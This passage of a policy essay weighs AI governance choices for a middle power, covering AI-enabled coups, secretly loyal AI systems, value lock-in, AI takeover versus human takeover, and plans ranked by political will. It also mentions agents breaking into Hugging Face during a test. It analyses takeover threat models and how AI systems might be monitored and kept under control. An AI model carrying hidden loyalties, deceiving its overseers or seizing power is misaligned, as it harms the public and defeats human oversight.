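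Medicines illustrate when partial measures work. A patient with a sprained ankle and dry eyes needs a rub for the ankle and drops for the eyes. If the pharmacy has run out of one, the other is still worth having. Another patient needs one pill for a heart condition and a second to treat the first pill's crippling side effects. Taking only one of these pills may be a bad idea.

Some AI policies, such as whistleblower protection and screening of synthetic DNA orders, deal with largely separate problems, so a government that can get only one of them should take it. A limit on training and a limit on chips depend more on each other, so getting only one may not be an improvement.

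A measure can also have no effect below a minimum size. Hammerton and Patra imagine a saver whose adviser recommends a $1,000 pension contribution because the government will match it, but who has only $900. If the government matches every dollar, contributing $900 is nearly as good, but if it matches only contributions of $1,000 or more, the saver gets no match. Similarly, inspectors who can visit 90% of large data centres may provide much less than 90% of the security, because a cheat needs only one data centre that inspectors can't visit.

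Before supporting a partial measure, officials should ask which missing measure it depended on, whether it works only above a minimum size, and who gains if only some developers comply. If they find no problem, they can go ahead, because demanding proof that nothing could go wrong would rule out nearly every policy.

### Who might hold superintelligence

If prevention fails, superintelligence could be controlled by one democracy, one autocracy, a small group inside a state, many separate actors, or no human at all. The first four outcomes assume that people can control such a system, which is a separate question.

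**One democracy dominates.** For the example country, the realistic candidate is the United States. Voters can remove its leaders, courts can overrule them and journalists can embarrass them. But foreigners can't vote there, and in June 2026 the American government cut off its allies along with everyone else. A foreign government should therefore score this outcome lower than an American citizen would.

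These checks also depend on soldiers, police and officials, because a leader who wanted to rule illegally has always needed them to carry out orders, and some of them could refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a leader with advanced enough AI could replace these people. They describe three ways a coup could happen. The head of a government or company might have AI systems built to be openly loyal to them. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people might have sole use of AI that is good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

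An AI-enabled coup would require AI that can do the work of an army and a civil service, which no existing system can. The plotters would also have to be well ahead of everyone who might stop them. That is plausible if one project has a long lead, and much less so if the courts, the legislature and rival companies all have comparable systems. The report has no past AI-enabled coup to cite, but leaders have often seized power without AI, and obedient AI would make it easier. I think the risk is also worth taking seriously because most of the remedies, such as audits for hidden loyalties, are worth having for ordinary security.

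The score for a dominant democracy should include the chance that it stops being a democracy. Suppose the example government gives 70 out of 100 to a world in which American checks on power survive and 10 to one in which a small group takes over, and puts the chance of a takeover at 30%. The outcome is worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52. Halving the chance of a takeover would raise the score to 61, which could be a larger gain than a better access contract would bring.

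**One autocracy.** An autocracy starts with weaker checks on power, so a coup would remove less. To foreigners it may look much like a dominant democracy, since neither gives them a vote, but some citizens of a democracy will object to how their government treats foreigners and can do so without going to prison. Autocracies have often softened after a ruler died, but that is less reassuring if AI can keep the ruler's policies in force.

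**A small group inside a state**, such as officials, officers or the managers of an AI company, could be worse than an established autocracy. People who seize power illegally may make worse rulers than most, and a new regime that relies on machines needs almost nobody's support, whereas a ruling party has to keep its own members content.

With **many actors**, nobody can dictate to everyone, and a country that one supplier treats badly can turn to another. The drawbacks are the racing and risk of war described earlier, and more chances for something to go wrong. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The danger is lower than this if the other four could contain the failure, and higher if racing makes all five careless.

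The outcome in which no human rules covers everything from extinction to AI systems that rule but treat people well. A single score hides more variation here than for any other outcome.

How long an outcome would last matters as much as how good it is at the start. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer. Human regimes change because rulers die, successors disagree and officials drift from their instructions. AI systems could keep exact copies of their goals in many places, check the copies against one another and repair any errors, so an institution they run could keep its purpose after its founders die.

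Lock-in requires people to know how to give AI the goals they intend, and somebody must want it. It also requires that no outside rival can overthrow the institution, so it is much more likely under a single dominant power than among many. A democracy could use the same methods for an attractive purpose, such as making free elections permanent, but many past majorities would also have used them to make their mistakes permanent.

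A sensible starting order for a middle power puts control by one democracy with working checks and control by many actors with shared safety rules close together at the top. Control by an autocracy comes next, slightly ahead of control by a small group. No human control comes last, though this is the most disputed placement.

### Whether a human ruler would be better than an AI one

In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a set of rough notes from January 2025, Davidson questions most people's assumption that any human ruler would be better than rule by AI. He compares an AI system that seizes power with a human who uses AI to do so. He observes that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does, whereas developers can choose what to reward in training and watch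 what their systems do.

Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to a system with great power and nobody to correct it, which weakens the argument. OpenAI's products are polite, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The comparison also has to be between the AI systems and the humans that would actually seize power. An AI that took over would, in almost every case, have rejected the most important thing its developers tried to teach it, so its good behaviour beforehand is poor evidence of how it would act afterwards. A human who stages a coup is also likely to be worse than average, but we know roughly how bad such people get. These points don't rule out Davidson's "might", but they give little support for a stronger claim.

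The opposite view is that a human dictator would be better than an AI with aims that no human shares. Even a selfish dictator has a body, friends and perhaps children, and is likely to value some of the things that other people value. People could also resist, persuade or outlive a dictator. The AI might have no use for people, or for anything they would recognise as worthwhile, and if it caused their extinction, there could be no recovery.

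Lock-in weakens the argument about recovery, because a ruler with loyal AI may never face a successful revolt and could bind their successors. A ruler whose machines do all the work also has less reason to keep subjects healthy and content. "Any human ruler" includes the cruellest, and many people would judge a regime worse than extinction if it permanently made most lives worse than no life at all.

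Loss of control does not always mean extinction, so the two need separate scores. An AI system might take power and leave people alive and comfortable, and that could well be better than life under a vicious dictator. The defensible claim is narrower than the usual one: extinction is worse than rule by most of the people likely to gain such power, and loss of control carries a serious risk of extinction. This claim justifies putting loss of control last in the example government's order, but it does not justify accepting a dictator, however vicious, to avoid a small chance of losing control.

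### Why an order is not enough

Suppose two officials in the example country rank the outcomes in the same order. A world without superintelligence is best, a world in which several democracies share control of it is second, and loss of control is worst. Both score the best outcome 100 and the worst 0, but one gives the middle outcome 60 and the other gives it 20.

They must choose between two plans. Campaigning for prevention has a 40% chance of success and otherwise ends in loss of control. The fallback reliably produces the middle outcome. Campaigning is worth 40 to both of them. The official who scores the fallback at 60 should take it, and the one who scores it at 20 should keep campaigning. Their order gave no hint of this disagreement. (Real plans are less tidy, since fallbacks can fail as well and a government can pursue both at once, which changes the calculation.)

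A score of 60 for the middle outcome means that the official would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. An adviser can find the score by starting with a gamble that the official would clearly accept and lowering the chance of the best outcome until the official hesitates.

Few people answer questions like this consistently. They tend to be more cautious when the adviser describes what they could gain, and more willing to gamble when the adviser describes the same choice in terms of what they could lose. It is better to ask both ways and record a range, such as 45 to 65. The officials only need to keep debating the number if the best plan changes within that range.

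### Ranking when people disagree about values

Officials may also disagree about what makes an outcome good. A minister who fears war above all and one who fears domination above all could give these invented scores:

| Who holds superintelligence | Minister who fears war | Minister who fears domination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One democracy | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Many actors | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| One autocracy | 50 | 10 | 30 |
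| A small group | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| No human | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both ministers rank control by a democracy above control by an autocracy, control by an autocracy above control by a small group, and all three above no human control. They disagree only about where control by many actors belongs in this ranking. Without settling that dispute, they can act together on anything that makes a coup or a loss of control less likely.

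They need a rule for the disputed part. Averaging the scores puts one democracy ahead by 65 to 60, but the order would reverse if the minister who fears domination had more than 57% of the weight. A cautious government might instead compare each option's lowest score, which also puts the democracy ahead, by 50 to 40. Neither rule is neutral, because giving everyone a scale from 0 to 100 assumes that every minister has the same amount at stake, and looking only at the lowest score lets the most pessimistic minister decide.

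Some disagreements are about how much people who might live later matter. If they matter as much as people alive now, extinction is far worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents every later life. But a permanent tyranny would harm every generation that lives under it, so whether it is better than extinction depends on whether those lives would be worth living.

When the scores are close and the moral disagreement is deep, there is a good case for choosing the outcome that people could most easily change later. A government that chose many competing actors and came to regret it may be able to negotiate a merger, but it could hardly break up a single power that had locked in its position. However, the outcome that is easiest to change may also be the least stable.

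### Comparing real options with real options

These scores are misleading if the government compares one option as it would really be with another as it appears in a proposal. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". He was criticizing Kenneth Arrow's argument that private firms invest too little in research because it is risky, so the government or some other non-profit body should pay for it. Demsetz objected that a flaw in the market doesn't show that the government would do better, so one has to examine both.

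*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) finds Demsetz's three versions of the mistake in AI policy. The first is to assume that the replacement must be better because the existing arrangement is bad, as when people call for human oversight without checking how well humans do the same job. The second is to assume that a rule has no drawbacks. Zhang's example is a Chinese regulation on generative AI whose list of forbidden content is so broad that chatbots refuse harmless questions. The third is to compare AI with a world in which people behave perfectly, as when people demand that machines give explanations no human decision-maker could give.

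The method is sound, but Zhang doesn't always apply it evenly. Zhang describes regulators as slow and lacking expertise, but says market pressure will lead companies to make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". This compares a real government with an idealised market. Zhang also recommends judging AI against a world where people live well with many risks, which works for biased or inaccurate chatbots but not for a risk that nobody would survive.

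In the example government's ranking, the mistake could favour almost any option. A supporter of American dominance may compare a United States whose courts and elections work perfectly with the most reckless race imaginable. Someone who prefers power spread among many actors may compare a stable balance with a dictatorship in Washington. A fair comparison is based on who would probably run each option, what would have to be given up to reach it, and how it would most likely fail.

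Prevention should also be scored in the form the government could actually achieve. It scores 100 only if nobody builds superintelligence, cheats or abuses the powers that enforce the ban. A real ban would need inspectors, limits on chips and some way to punish violators, and whoever ran it could misuse those powers or fail to notice a hidden project. If the government thinks an achievable ban is worth 75, that is the figure to compare with the fallbacks, and a fallback that looked hopeless next to 100 may be worth reconsidering.

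## Dividing effort between prevention and a fallback

Suppose the example government has thirty diplomats and technical staff who understand AI. It has scored the outcomes and now has to decide what these people should work on. It can't decide this from the scores alone, because effort is worth most where it changes the result. A government could prefer prevention to every other outcome and still do more good by working on a fallback, if it couldn't affect the odds of prevention.

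### Comparing the two uses of effort

To begin with, let all thirty work on the same thing. Three values matter:

- V₁ is the value of prevention, in the form the government could actually get.
- V₂ is the value of superintelligence with well-shaped access, for instance a world in which the country has a dependable supply and no single state can dictate to it.
- V₃ is the value of superintelligence without such arrangements.

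V₂ and V₃ are averages, and both include the chance that nobody can control the system.

If the staff work on prevention, it happens with probability p. If they don't, other people may still bring it about, with probability p₀. Shaping access matters only if prevention fails, and it then succeeds with probability q. (For simplicity, assume that access turns out badly unless the staff work on it.) The two choices are worth:

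Work on prevention: pV₁ + (1 − p)V₃

Work on shaping access: p₀V₁ + (1 − p₀)(qV₂ + (1 − q)V₃)

Prevention is the better use of effort when the first line is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

(p − p₀)(V₁ − V₃) > (1 − p₀) × q × (V₂ − V₃)

The left side is what the staff add to the chance of prevention, times the gain from prevention. It uses p − p₀ instead of p to leave out the chance that a halt would have happened without them. The right side is the chance that the work on access is needed and succeeds, times the improvement it brings.

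With the invented figures V₁ = 100, V₂ = 60, V₃ = 10, p = 10% and p₀ = 5%, the left side is 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 and the right side is 0.95 × 50 × q = 47.5q. Shaping access is then the better use of staff if q is more than about 9%. An official who thinks the country has a one-in-five chance of securing good access should therefore assign the staff to shaping access, even though prevention would be a much better outcome.

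If another official scores V₂ at only 20, the right side is 9.5q, and shaping access is the better choice only if q is more than about 47%. The two officials need to discuss how good shaped access would be, because more debate about the odds of prevention won't settle their disagreement.

Five percentage points is a generous estimate of how much one middle power can raise the chance of a worldwide halt. If it can add only half a point, the threshold for q falls from 9% to just under 1%, and almost any useful work on access looks better than prevention. This reasoning can go badly wrong when many countries follow it. Suppose ten countries could each add half a point, and each has a 5% chance of securing good access if it works on that instead. Working on access is worth about 2.4 to each country, and its own work on prevention only 0.45, so each chooses access. Yet if all ten worked on prevention,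 each would gain 4.5. A country that can make a binding agreement with the other nine should therefore use the coalition's figures in the formula.

### When to split the effort

If half the staff would achieve exactly half as much on either task, the government should put everyone on the better one. Splitting the staff makes sense when the first few people on each task would achieve most of the benefit.

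Suppose all thirty people would add five points to the chance of prevention, but the best fifteen would add four. If all thirty worked on access, they would have a 20% chance of success, and fifteen would have a 15% chance. With the original values, putting everyone on prevention is worth 19, putting everyone on access is worth 24, and splitting them evenly is worth 24.9. Without falling returns, the even split would be worth only 21.4.

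Other work achieves little until it has enough staff. Three people can't run a laboratory that certifies AI chips, and a half-staffed embassy team may never get a meeting with anyone influential. A government whose tasks are like this should pick one and do it properly.

The staff aren't interchangeable either. A lawyer with twenty years in arms control may be excellent at drafting a treaty but unable to negotiate a contract for computing services. Moving her to the fallback because it came out ahead in the formula would waste her skills. After the even split above, raising the chance of prevention by a percentage point is worth nearly twice as much as raising the chance of good access by a point. She should therefore stay on prevention if she would add more than about half a point there for every point she would add on access.

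A few measures help with both prevention and the fallback, including some that Winter and Bullock recommend, and the government can start on those while it is still debating V₂. Verification is probably the best of them, because a customer country could use the same methods that check a limit on training to confirm that its supplier is running the model it promised.

Transparency rules can help governments see earlier that a halt is needed and what access to ask for. Security against theft helps protect both a halt and an agreement to share control, since either could fail if someone stole a finished model and built on it. But good security also helps a leading company stay ahead, which a government worried about concentration of power should count as a drawback.

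### When the fallback makes prevention less likely

So far p₀ has stayed at 5% whatever the staff did, but work on a fallback may lower it. The effect can be physical, as with the data centres in Forethought's plan, or political, if voters relax or other governments conclude that the country has given up.

If preparing the fallback cuts p₀ from 5% to 2%, the formula has to use 2% for the option of shaping access. With V₂ at 60, prevention now gains 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 and shaping access gains 0.98 × 50 × q = 49q, so the threshold for q rises to about 15%.

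| Chance of success on access above which the fallback wins | V₂ = 60 | V₂ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback leaves p₀ at 5% | 9% | 47% |
| Fallback cuts p₀ to 2% | 15% | 73% |

When prevention is already unlikely to succeed, a fallback can do only limited damage to its chances. Even if the fallback eliminated the whole 5%, the threshold in the first column would rise only to 18%. The damage can be much greater when prevention has a fair chance. If p₀ is 30% and the staff could raise it to 35%, the threshold starts at about 13%. A fallback that did the same proportional damage, cutting 30% to 12%, would raise the threshold to 47%. Governments should therefore be most careful with fallbacks while prevention still looks achievable.

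### What people do when they hear of a fallback

The nearest well-studied case is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance from particles in the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Critics have long worried that people who hear of it will care less about cutting emissions. Researchers call this moral hazard, by analogy with a homeowner who is less careful with candles because they have fire insurance. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that public debate already leans towards such supplementary measures and that this probably deters emission cuts, so people should redouble their efforts to cut emissions.

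The main experimental support for the worry comes from Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*. They had Americans read about geoengineering and found that some descriptions of it reduced support for cutting emissions, among conservatives and others alike. Later researchers disagree about how broadly this result applies. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, attribute it to a very optimistic description, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more", and report that a more moderate one had no such effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, interpret the same experiment as showing that every description reduced support, though by varying amounts.

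Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo then ran a stricter test with 2,284 Americans. They registered their analysis in advance, hid the study's purpose by including texts on other topics, and let participants donate money they had just earned. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% donated to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary emission cuts and 14.8% of those who read nothing on climate. The share who clicked on a climate petition also barely differed, at 15% to 16% in every group.

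Their conclusion that no meaningful effect exists is a little too strong. Their test rules out a change of more than about five percentage points in the share who donate. But only 15% donated to begin with, so the test doesn't rule out a fall of a quarter in that share.

Antoan and colleagues also registered their study plan in advance, and surveyed 2,509 Americans. Neither a balanced text on solar geoengineering nor one on cutting emissions significantly changed average support for climate policies. But people who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology would solve the problem without emission cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). They may have seen a plan to spray sulphur into the sky as a sign of how serious climate change was.

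In the largest test, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group and counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter (*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*). Mentioning geoengineering made little difference unless the message was extreme. However, liking a page takes almost no effort, and a Harvard programme on solar geoengineering that Wagner co-directed helped fund the research.

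One survey offers weak evidence of the opposite, that a fallback increases support for the main plan. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 Americans how they would vote on a carbon tax. Support was 68.7% among those who had read about solar geoengineering and 65.5% among the rest. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in six if the text had no effect). It was statistically significant only after they adjusted for other answers, some of which people gave after reading the text. Antoan and colleagues warn that adjusting for such answers can bias a result.

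### Games in which others can use the fallback

People answer surveys individually, but climate policy and AI policy both depend on what each party expects the others to do. Some economists have therefore tested the question in group games. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), by Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 120 students played in groups of three. Each player had 100 units of money per round and could invest some of it to protect the whole group from a coming loss. In half the sessions, players learned after five rounds that they would have a fallback, a free but imperfect technology that any one of them could deploy for everyone. From then on they invested 41 units on average, compared with 33 in the groups without it (p = 0.029).

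The most likely reason is that players feared one another. They wanted different amounts of the technology, and the player who wanted the most set the level for everyone. The others could make the technology less necessary by investing more at the start.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, varied the odds that a fallback technology would fail. The technology either saved everyone's money or destroyed all of it, and players knew the odds beforehand. Standard theory predicted that groups would invest nothing in prevention when the technology had a 90% chance of working. Investment didn't fall as predicted, but it didn't rise significantly either. It rose when failure was more likely, so a fallback seems to spur people to invest more in prevention only if it frightens them.

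In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player in each group acted as policymaker. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected the others to contribute less, so they didn't use it, which left everyone worse off. A government can similarly give up a useful fallback because it wrongly expects people to put less effort into prevention.

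### Backup plans and effort

A fallback could also weaken the effort of people working on the main plan. Shin and Milkman (2016) tested this in four experiments in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*. Participants could earn a small reward by doing well at unscrambling sentences. Before starting, some had to think about what they would do if they missed the reward, such as where else on campus they could find free food. They didn't have to act on the plan, so it took no time from the task.

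| Participants | Reward | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Without one | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 at a university | A snack | 4.21 | 4.48 | 0.3 |
| 119 online | Skipping a five-minute study | 6.67 | 7.23 | 0.6 |
| 368 online | Skipping a five-minute study | 6.80 | 7.14 | 0.3 |
| 134 at a university | $1 | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.5 |

Extra control groups in the two online experiments helped rule out the explanations that people were tired or thought the reward was easy to replace. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they wanted the dollar less, and this accounted for about a third of the gap between the groups. Shin and Milkman suggest that a backup plan makes failure less painful to imagine.

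They repeated their own result three times, which is better than a single experiment, but the task was always the same and the rewards were tiny. Five of the six comparisons with a control group were significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and that many results so close to the threshold are less reassuring than they look. A minister should not rely on the effect until another team finds it in people working for months on something they care about.

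Shin and Milkman expect the effect only where success depends on effort, and they expect it to be weaker where the backup is much less attractive than the goal or where someone else made the plan. In another of their experiments, having a second route to the same goal increased people's commitment to that goal. For a government, a second route to prevention would be something like a chip agreement pursued alongside a treaty on training.

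### What carries over to governments

The surveys are decent evidence that a balanced public statement about a fallback won't do much to turn voters against the main plan. They are weaker evidence about governments, which don't form policy the way people answer a survey. Wagner said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, an essay on his website, calls the crowding out of emission cuts "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as one more reason to do too little. This is compatible with his Facebook study, which found little effect on the public.

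The same could happen with AI. If a fallback involves buying AI services or building data centres, companies, workers and officials come to depend on it. They have reasons to oppose a halt, and they will still be meeting with the minister long after a survey respondent has forgotten the text.

The reassuring part of the climate evidence may also not apply to an AI fallback, because the fallback may be too attractive. Solar geoengineering frightens people, and in the games a risky technology increased investment while a nearly safe one did not. Access to advanced AI offers better hospitals and faster-growing firms, probably before any danger is visible. If ministers describe it that way, their description will resemble the optimistic framing that reduced support for emission cuts.

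The findings on backup plans apply mainly to the people doing the work. A negotiator who knows that a comfortable access deal is available may push less hard for a limit on training. At most, this loses whatever her full effort would have added to the chance of a halt, which might be half a percentage point for a small state but could be far more for a superpower.

In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin advises people to consider waiting to make a backup plan until they have done everything they can for the main goal. That suits a student applying for jobs, but not a government whose bargaining power is shrinking. Instead of waiting, the government could have a separate team draft the fallback, so that the people negotiating for prevention don't have to keep thinking about failure.

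### Giving up one's own retreat

There is also an argument for deliberately having no fallback. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a bargainer can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to fight.

A country that makes equipment every advanced chip factory needs could try the same with AI. It might pass a law that bans sales to anyone training superintelligence and bars its own government from granting an exemption in exchange for access to such a system. An AI company could then no longer hope to trade access for an exemption, so it would have more reason to accept a limit.

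This works only if the other side sees the commitment, believes that the country can't reverse it, and would lose something by holding out. The example government doesn't meet the last condition. Its promise never to use American superintelligence would leave the country's own hospitals worse off while doing little harm to the United States. Even if a country has something to withhold, both sides may make commitments they can't reverse and end up in the fight that each expected the other to avoid.

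Splitting the staff evenly between prevention and a fallback was worth 24.9. With no fallback, prevention would need a nearly 17% chance of success to be worth as much, but the whole staff could achieve only 10% by ordinary means. Giving up the fallback would therefore have to raise the chance by about seven points through its effect on other governments and companies.

In a milder version of the argument, campaigners can reasonably object that when a government publishes a plan for living with superintelligence, others conclude that it expects prevention to fail. Allies then look for their own deals, and companies stop worrying about a ban. This objection is strongest when the plan comes as a surprise, for instance when a country that has led the call for a halt announces an access agreement. It is weaker against an ordinary contingency plan, just as few people think a finance ministry has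 given up on growth because it has a plan for a recession.

The main reply is that an actor with no fallback gets the worst outcome whenever prevention fails. On the invented figures, prevention fails nine times in ten even when all thirty people work on it, and the country is then left with 10 when it might have had 60. Refusing to prepare would be admirable if it made failure much less likely, but if it mostly makes the government look more determined, it exposes citizens to a much worse outcome for the sake of appearances.

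A fallback can also put pressure on the other side. Cherry and colleagues mention theoretical work on climate treaties in which a credible threat of future geoengineering leads self-interested countries to cut emissions sooner. A middle power's fallback would work this way with AI only if a superpower disliked it more than a limit on AI, and few middle powers have such a fallback.

Secrecy is a poor way to avoid the charge of surrender. Parliament has to fund any sizeable fallback, and a leaked one looks more like surrender than an announced one. The government would do better to publish the conditions under which the fallback takes effect, and to keep arguing for prevention in the same speech. It can keep the details of its negotiating position private.

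### Signs that the fallback is taking over

Even a government that intends to pursue both aims can drift into pursuing one. The fallback produces contracts and opening ceremonies, while a year of good work on prevention may produce nothing that a minister can show anyone. Some signs of drift are easy to check:

- Staff or money has moved to the fallback although nobody has lowered the estimate for prevention. If the odds haven't changed, something else is driving the shift.
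- The country has accepted terms that restrict what it may say or vote for. A supplier who asks a customer not to back limits on training is buying off the main aim.
- Officials cite the fallback as a reason why prevention is no longer urgent. In the formula, even a fully successful fallback leaves the country 40 points short of prevention.
- Parts of the fallback meant only for the case in which prevention fails are already running. Early talks and training are preparation, but a data centre that is switched on has passed that point.
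- The same minister answers for both, and only the fallback has targets.

Moving effort from prevention to the fallback can be reasonable. If a treaty collapses, the estimated chance of prevention succeeding should fall, and people should move to the fallback. The government only needs to be able to identify the event that justified the move.

A fixed minimum for prevention is a crude safeguard, but it is easy to enforce. The government could keep at least ten of the thirty working on prevention until the next review, however the access talks are going. It could also give those ten a separate budget and a direct line to the prime minister, so that the team negotiating for access can't quietly borrow them when a deadline approaches.

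## Plans matched to how much political support exists

Governments and companies can slow AI down by a few months, a few years or a decade without preventing it altogether. The formula for dividing the thirty staff covered only two outcomes, prevention or no prevention. How long a delay lasts depends mostly on how many powerful people want it. No planner knows that in advance, so several researchers have drawn up sets of plans, one for each level of support.

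### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, orders five plans by the political will they need. With more political will, people have longer to work on safety before somebody builds AI that could take over.

| Plan | Support it assumes | Time for safety work | What people do with it |
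|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years | Run a focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company spends its own lead | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then hand off to AI quickly |
| D | A small team inside a company | Hardly any, with limited computing power | Get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a handoff |
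| E | Almost none | Almost none | Try to build political will |

In a handoff, AI systems take over research from people, including research on how to make later systems safe. This works only if the systems are honest about what they find. With ten years, researchers could test for honesty many times and start again when something went wrong. A company with a five-month lead can't, and Greenblatt accepts that its handoff may be "janky". Under Plan D, most of the company isn't slowing down, so the safety team gets only a small share of the computers. Plan E involves little safety work, because the useful thing to do in that situation is to win enough support to move to a better plan.

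Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which assumes a great deal of political support, and 75% under Plan E, which assumes almost none. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on political support.

The figures cover only the risk of AI takeover. A middle power that also fears domination would rate Plan B lower, because the plan involves an American lead of up to three years, which a concentration of power would require.

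### AI 2040 and its alternatives

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, reuses the letters A to D for somewhat different plans. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election in the scenario, and the winner must then choose a plan.

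Plan A is a verified slowdown that the United States and China agree on. Daniel Kokotajlo describes its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

1. **Buy time.** Governments ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better and progress becomes extremely fast.
2. **Make research fully transparent.** Developers publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they train models and which values they train into them. Customers' conversations stay private.
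3. **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries get the chance to catch up, so nobody has a monopoly. Kokotajlo expects this to follow largely from the first two principles.
4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, the computing capacity that companies built under it goes too.

AI would keep improving until it outperformed top human experts in the mid-2030s, and development would then pause. By that stage, independently trained AI systems would monitor one another while teams of testers tried to defeat the safeguards. Once researchers were satisfied that the expert-level systems were honest, they would have vast numbers of them work on alignment (giving AI the aims its makers intend). The hope is that these systems could design successors that people can understand or even prove safe. If they couldn't, the pause could continue indefinitely.

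This is a slowdown only compared with the race. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi thinks these economic projections are too optimistic but that the plan would still work with much smaller ones.

Kokotajlo argues that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which governments could declare and inspect. He estimates that the verification equipment would cost 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. His group considered how the Chinese Communist Party might hide a project under a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that it would fall behind the open projects.

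He also replies to people like Koonin, who think a small hidden cluster could produce something dangerous. Anyone who expects such a cluster to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centres operating openly to get there in a few months. So the harder a treaty is to enforce, the more dangerous the present race must be. This is a good argument against complacency, but the treaty would still be just as hard to enforce.

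AI 2040 has four alternatives to Plan A:

- **Plan B** slows American AI down a little and sabotages Chinese AI so that it can't overtake.
- **Plan C** spends the American lead on safeguards. Since the aim is still to beat China, they can't cost more than a few months.
- **Plan D** stands for "do nothing" or "default". The companies race.
- **Plan S** shuts it all down.

A president could start with Plan B, C or D, or fall back on one of them after negotiations fail. In the group's short stories about these plans, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. A planner who wants Plan A can work on that obstacle now by developing inspection methods that reveal less to the other side.

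Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. The range is not settled, since Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, for reasons he explained to Lawfare.

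His group has run about 100 role-playing exercises with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the two superpowers already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence for the plan, because getting the superpowers interested is the hardest step, and the people running the games had a plan to recommend. The failures are more informative. In roughly two games, the players restricted computing power without opening up the research. Several years later they had learned little about alignment, a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. In another game the AI was aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

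Kokotajlo now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to match it. He tentatively suggests requiring frontier companies to devote 80% of their computing budget to serving customers and 20% to research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%.

A one-sided slowdown can backfire if a careless rival gets ahead, as in the earlier example of the two developers. Kokotajlo thinks China would gain only a little, because much of its progress comes from copying American work and would slow down too. He may be right, but his argument depends on an estimate of how much China copies, and a government would want better evidence before relying on that estimate.

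### If the deal breaks down

Plan A could create the compute overhang described earlier, because companies keep building data centres while the plan lasts. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

The remedy from Kokotajlo's group is to let each side destroy the other's new data centres. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with little bloodshed. The operators would presumably destroy the chips before a seizure to keep them from the enemy, leaving both sides roughly where they were before the deal. Kokotajlo would use both methods, and would accept other host countries if Mongolia and Canada refused.

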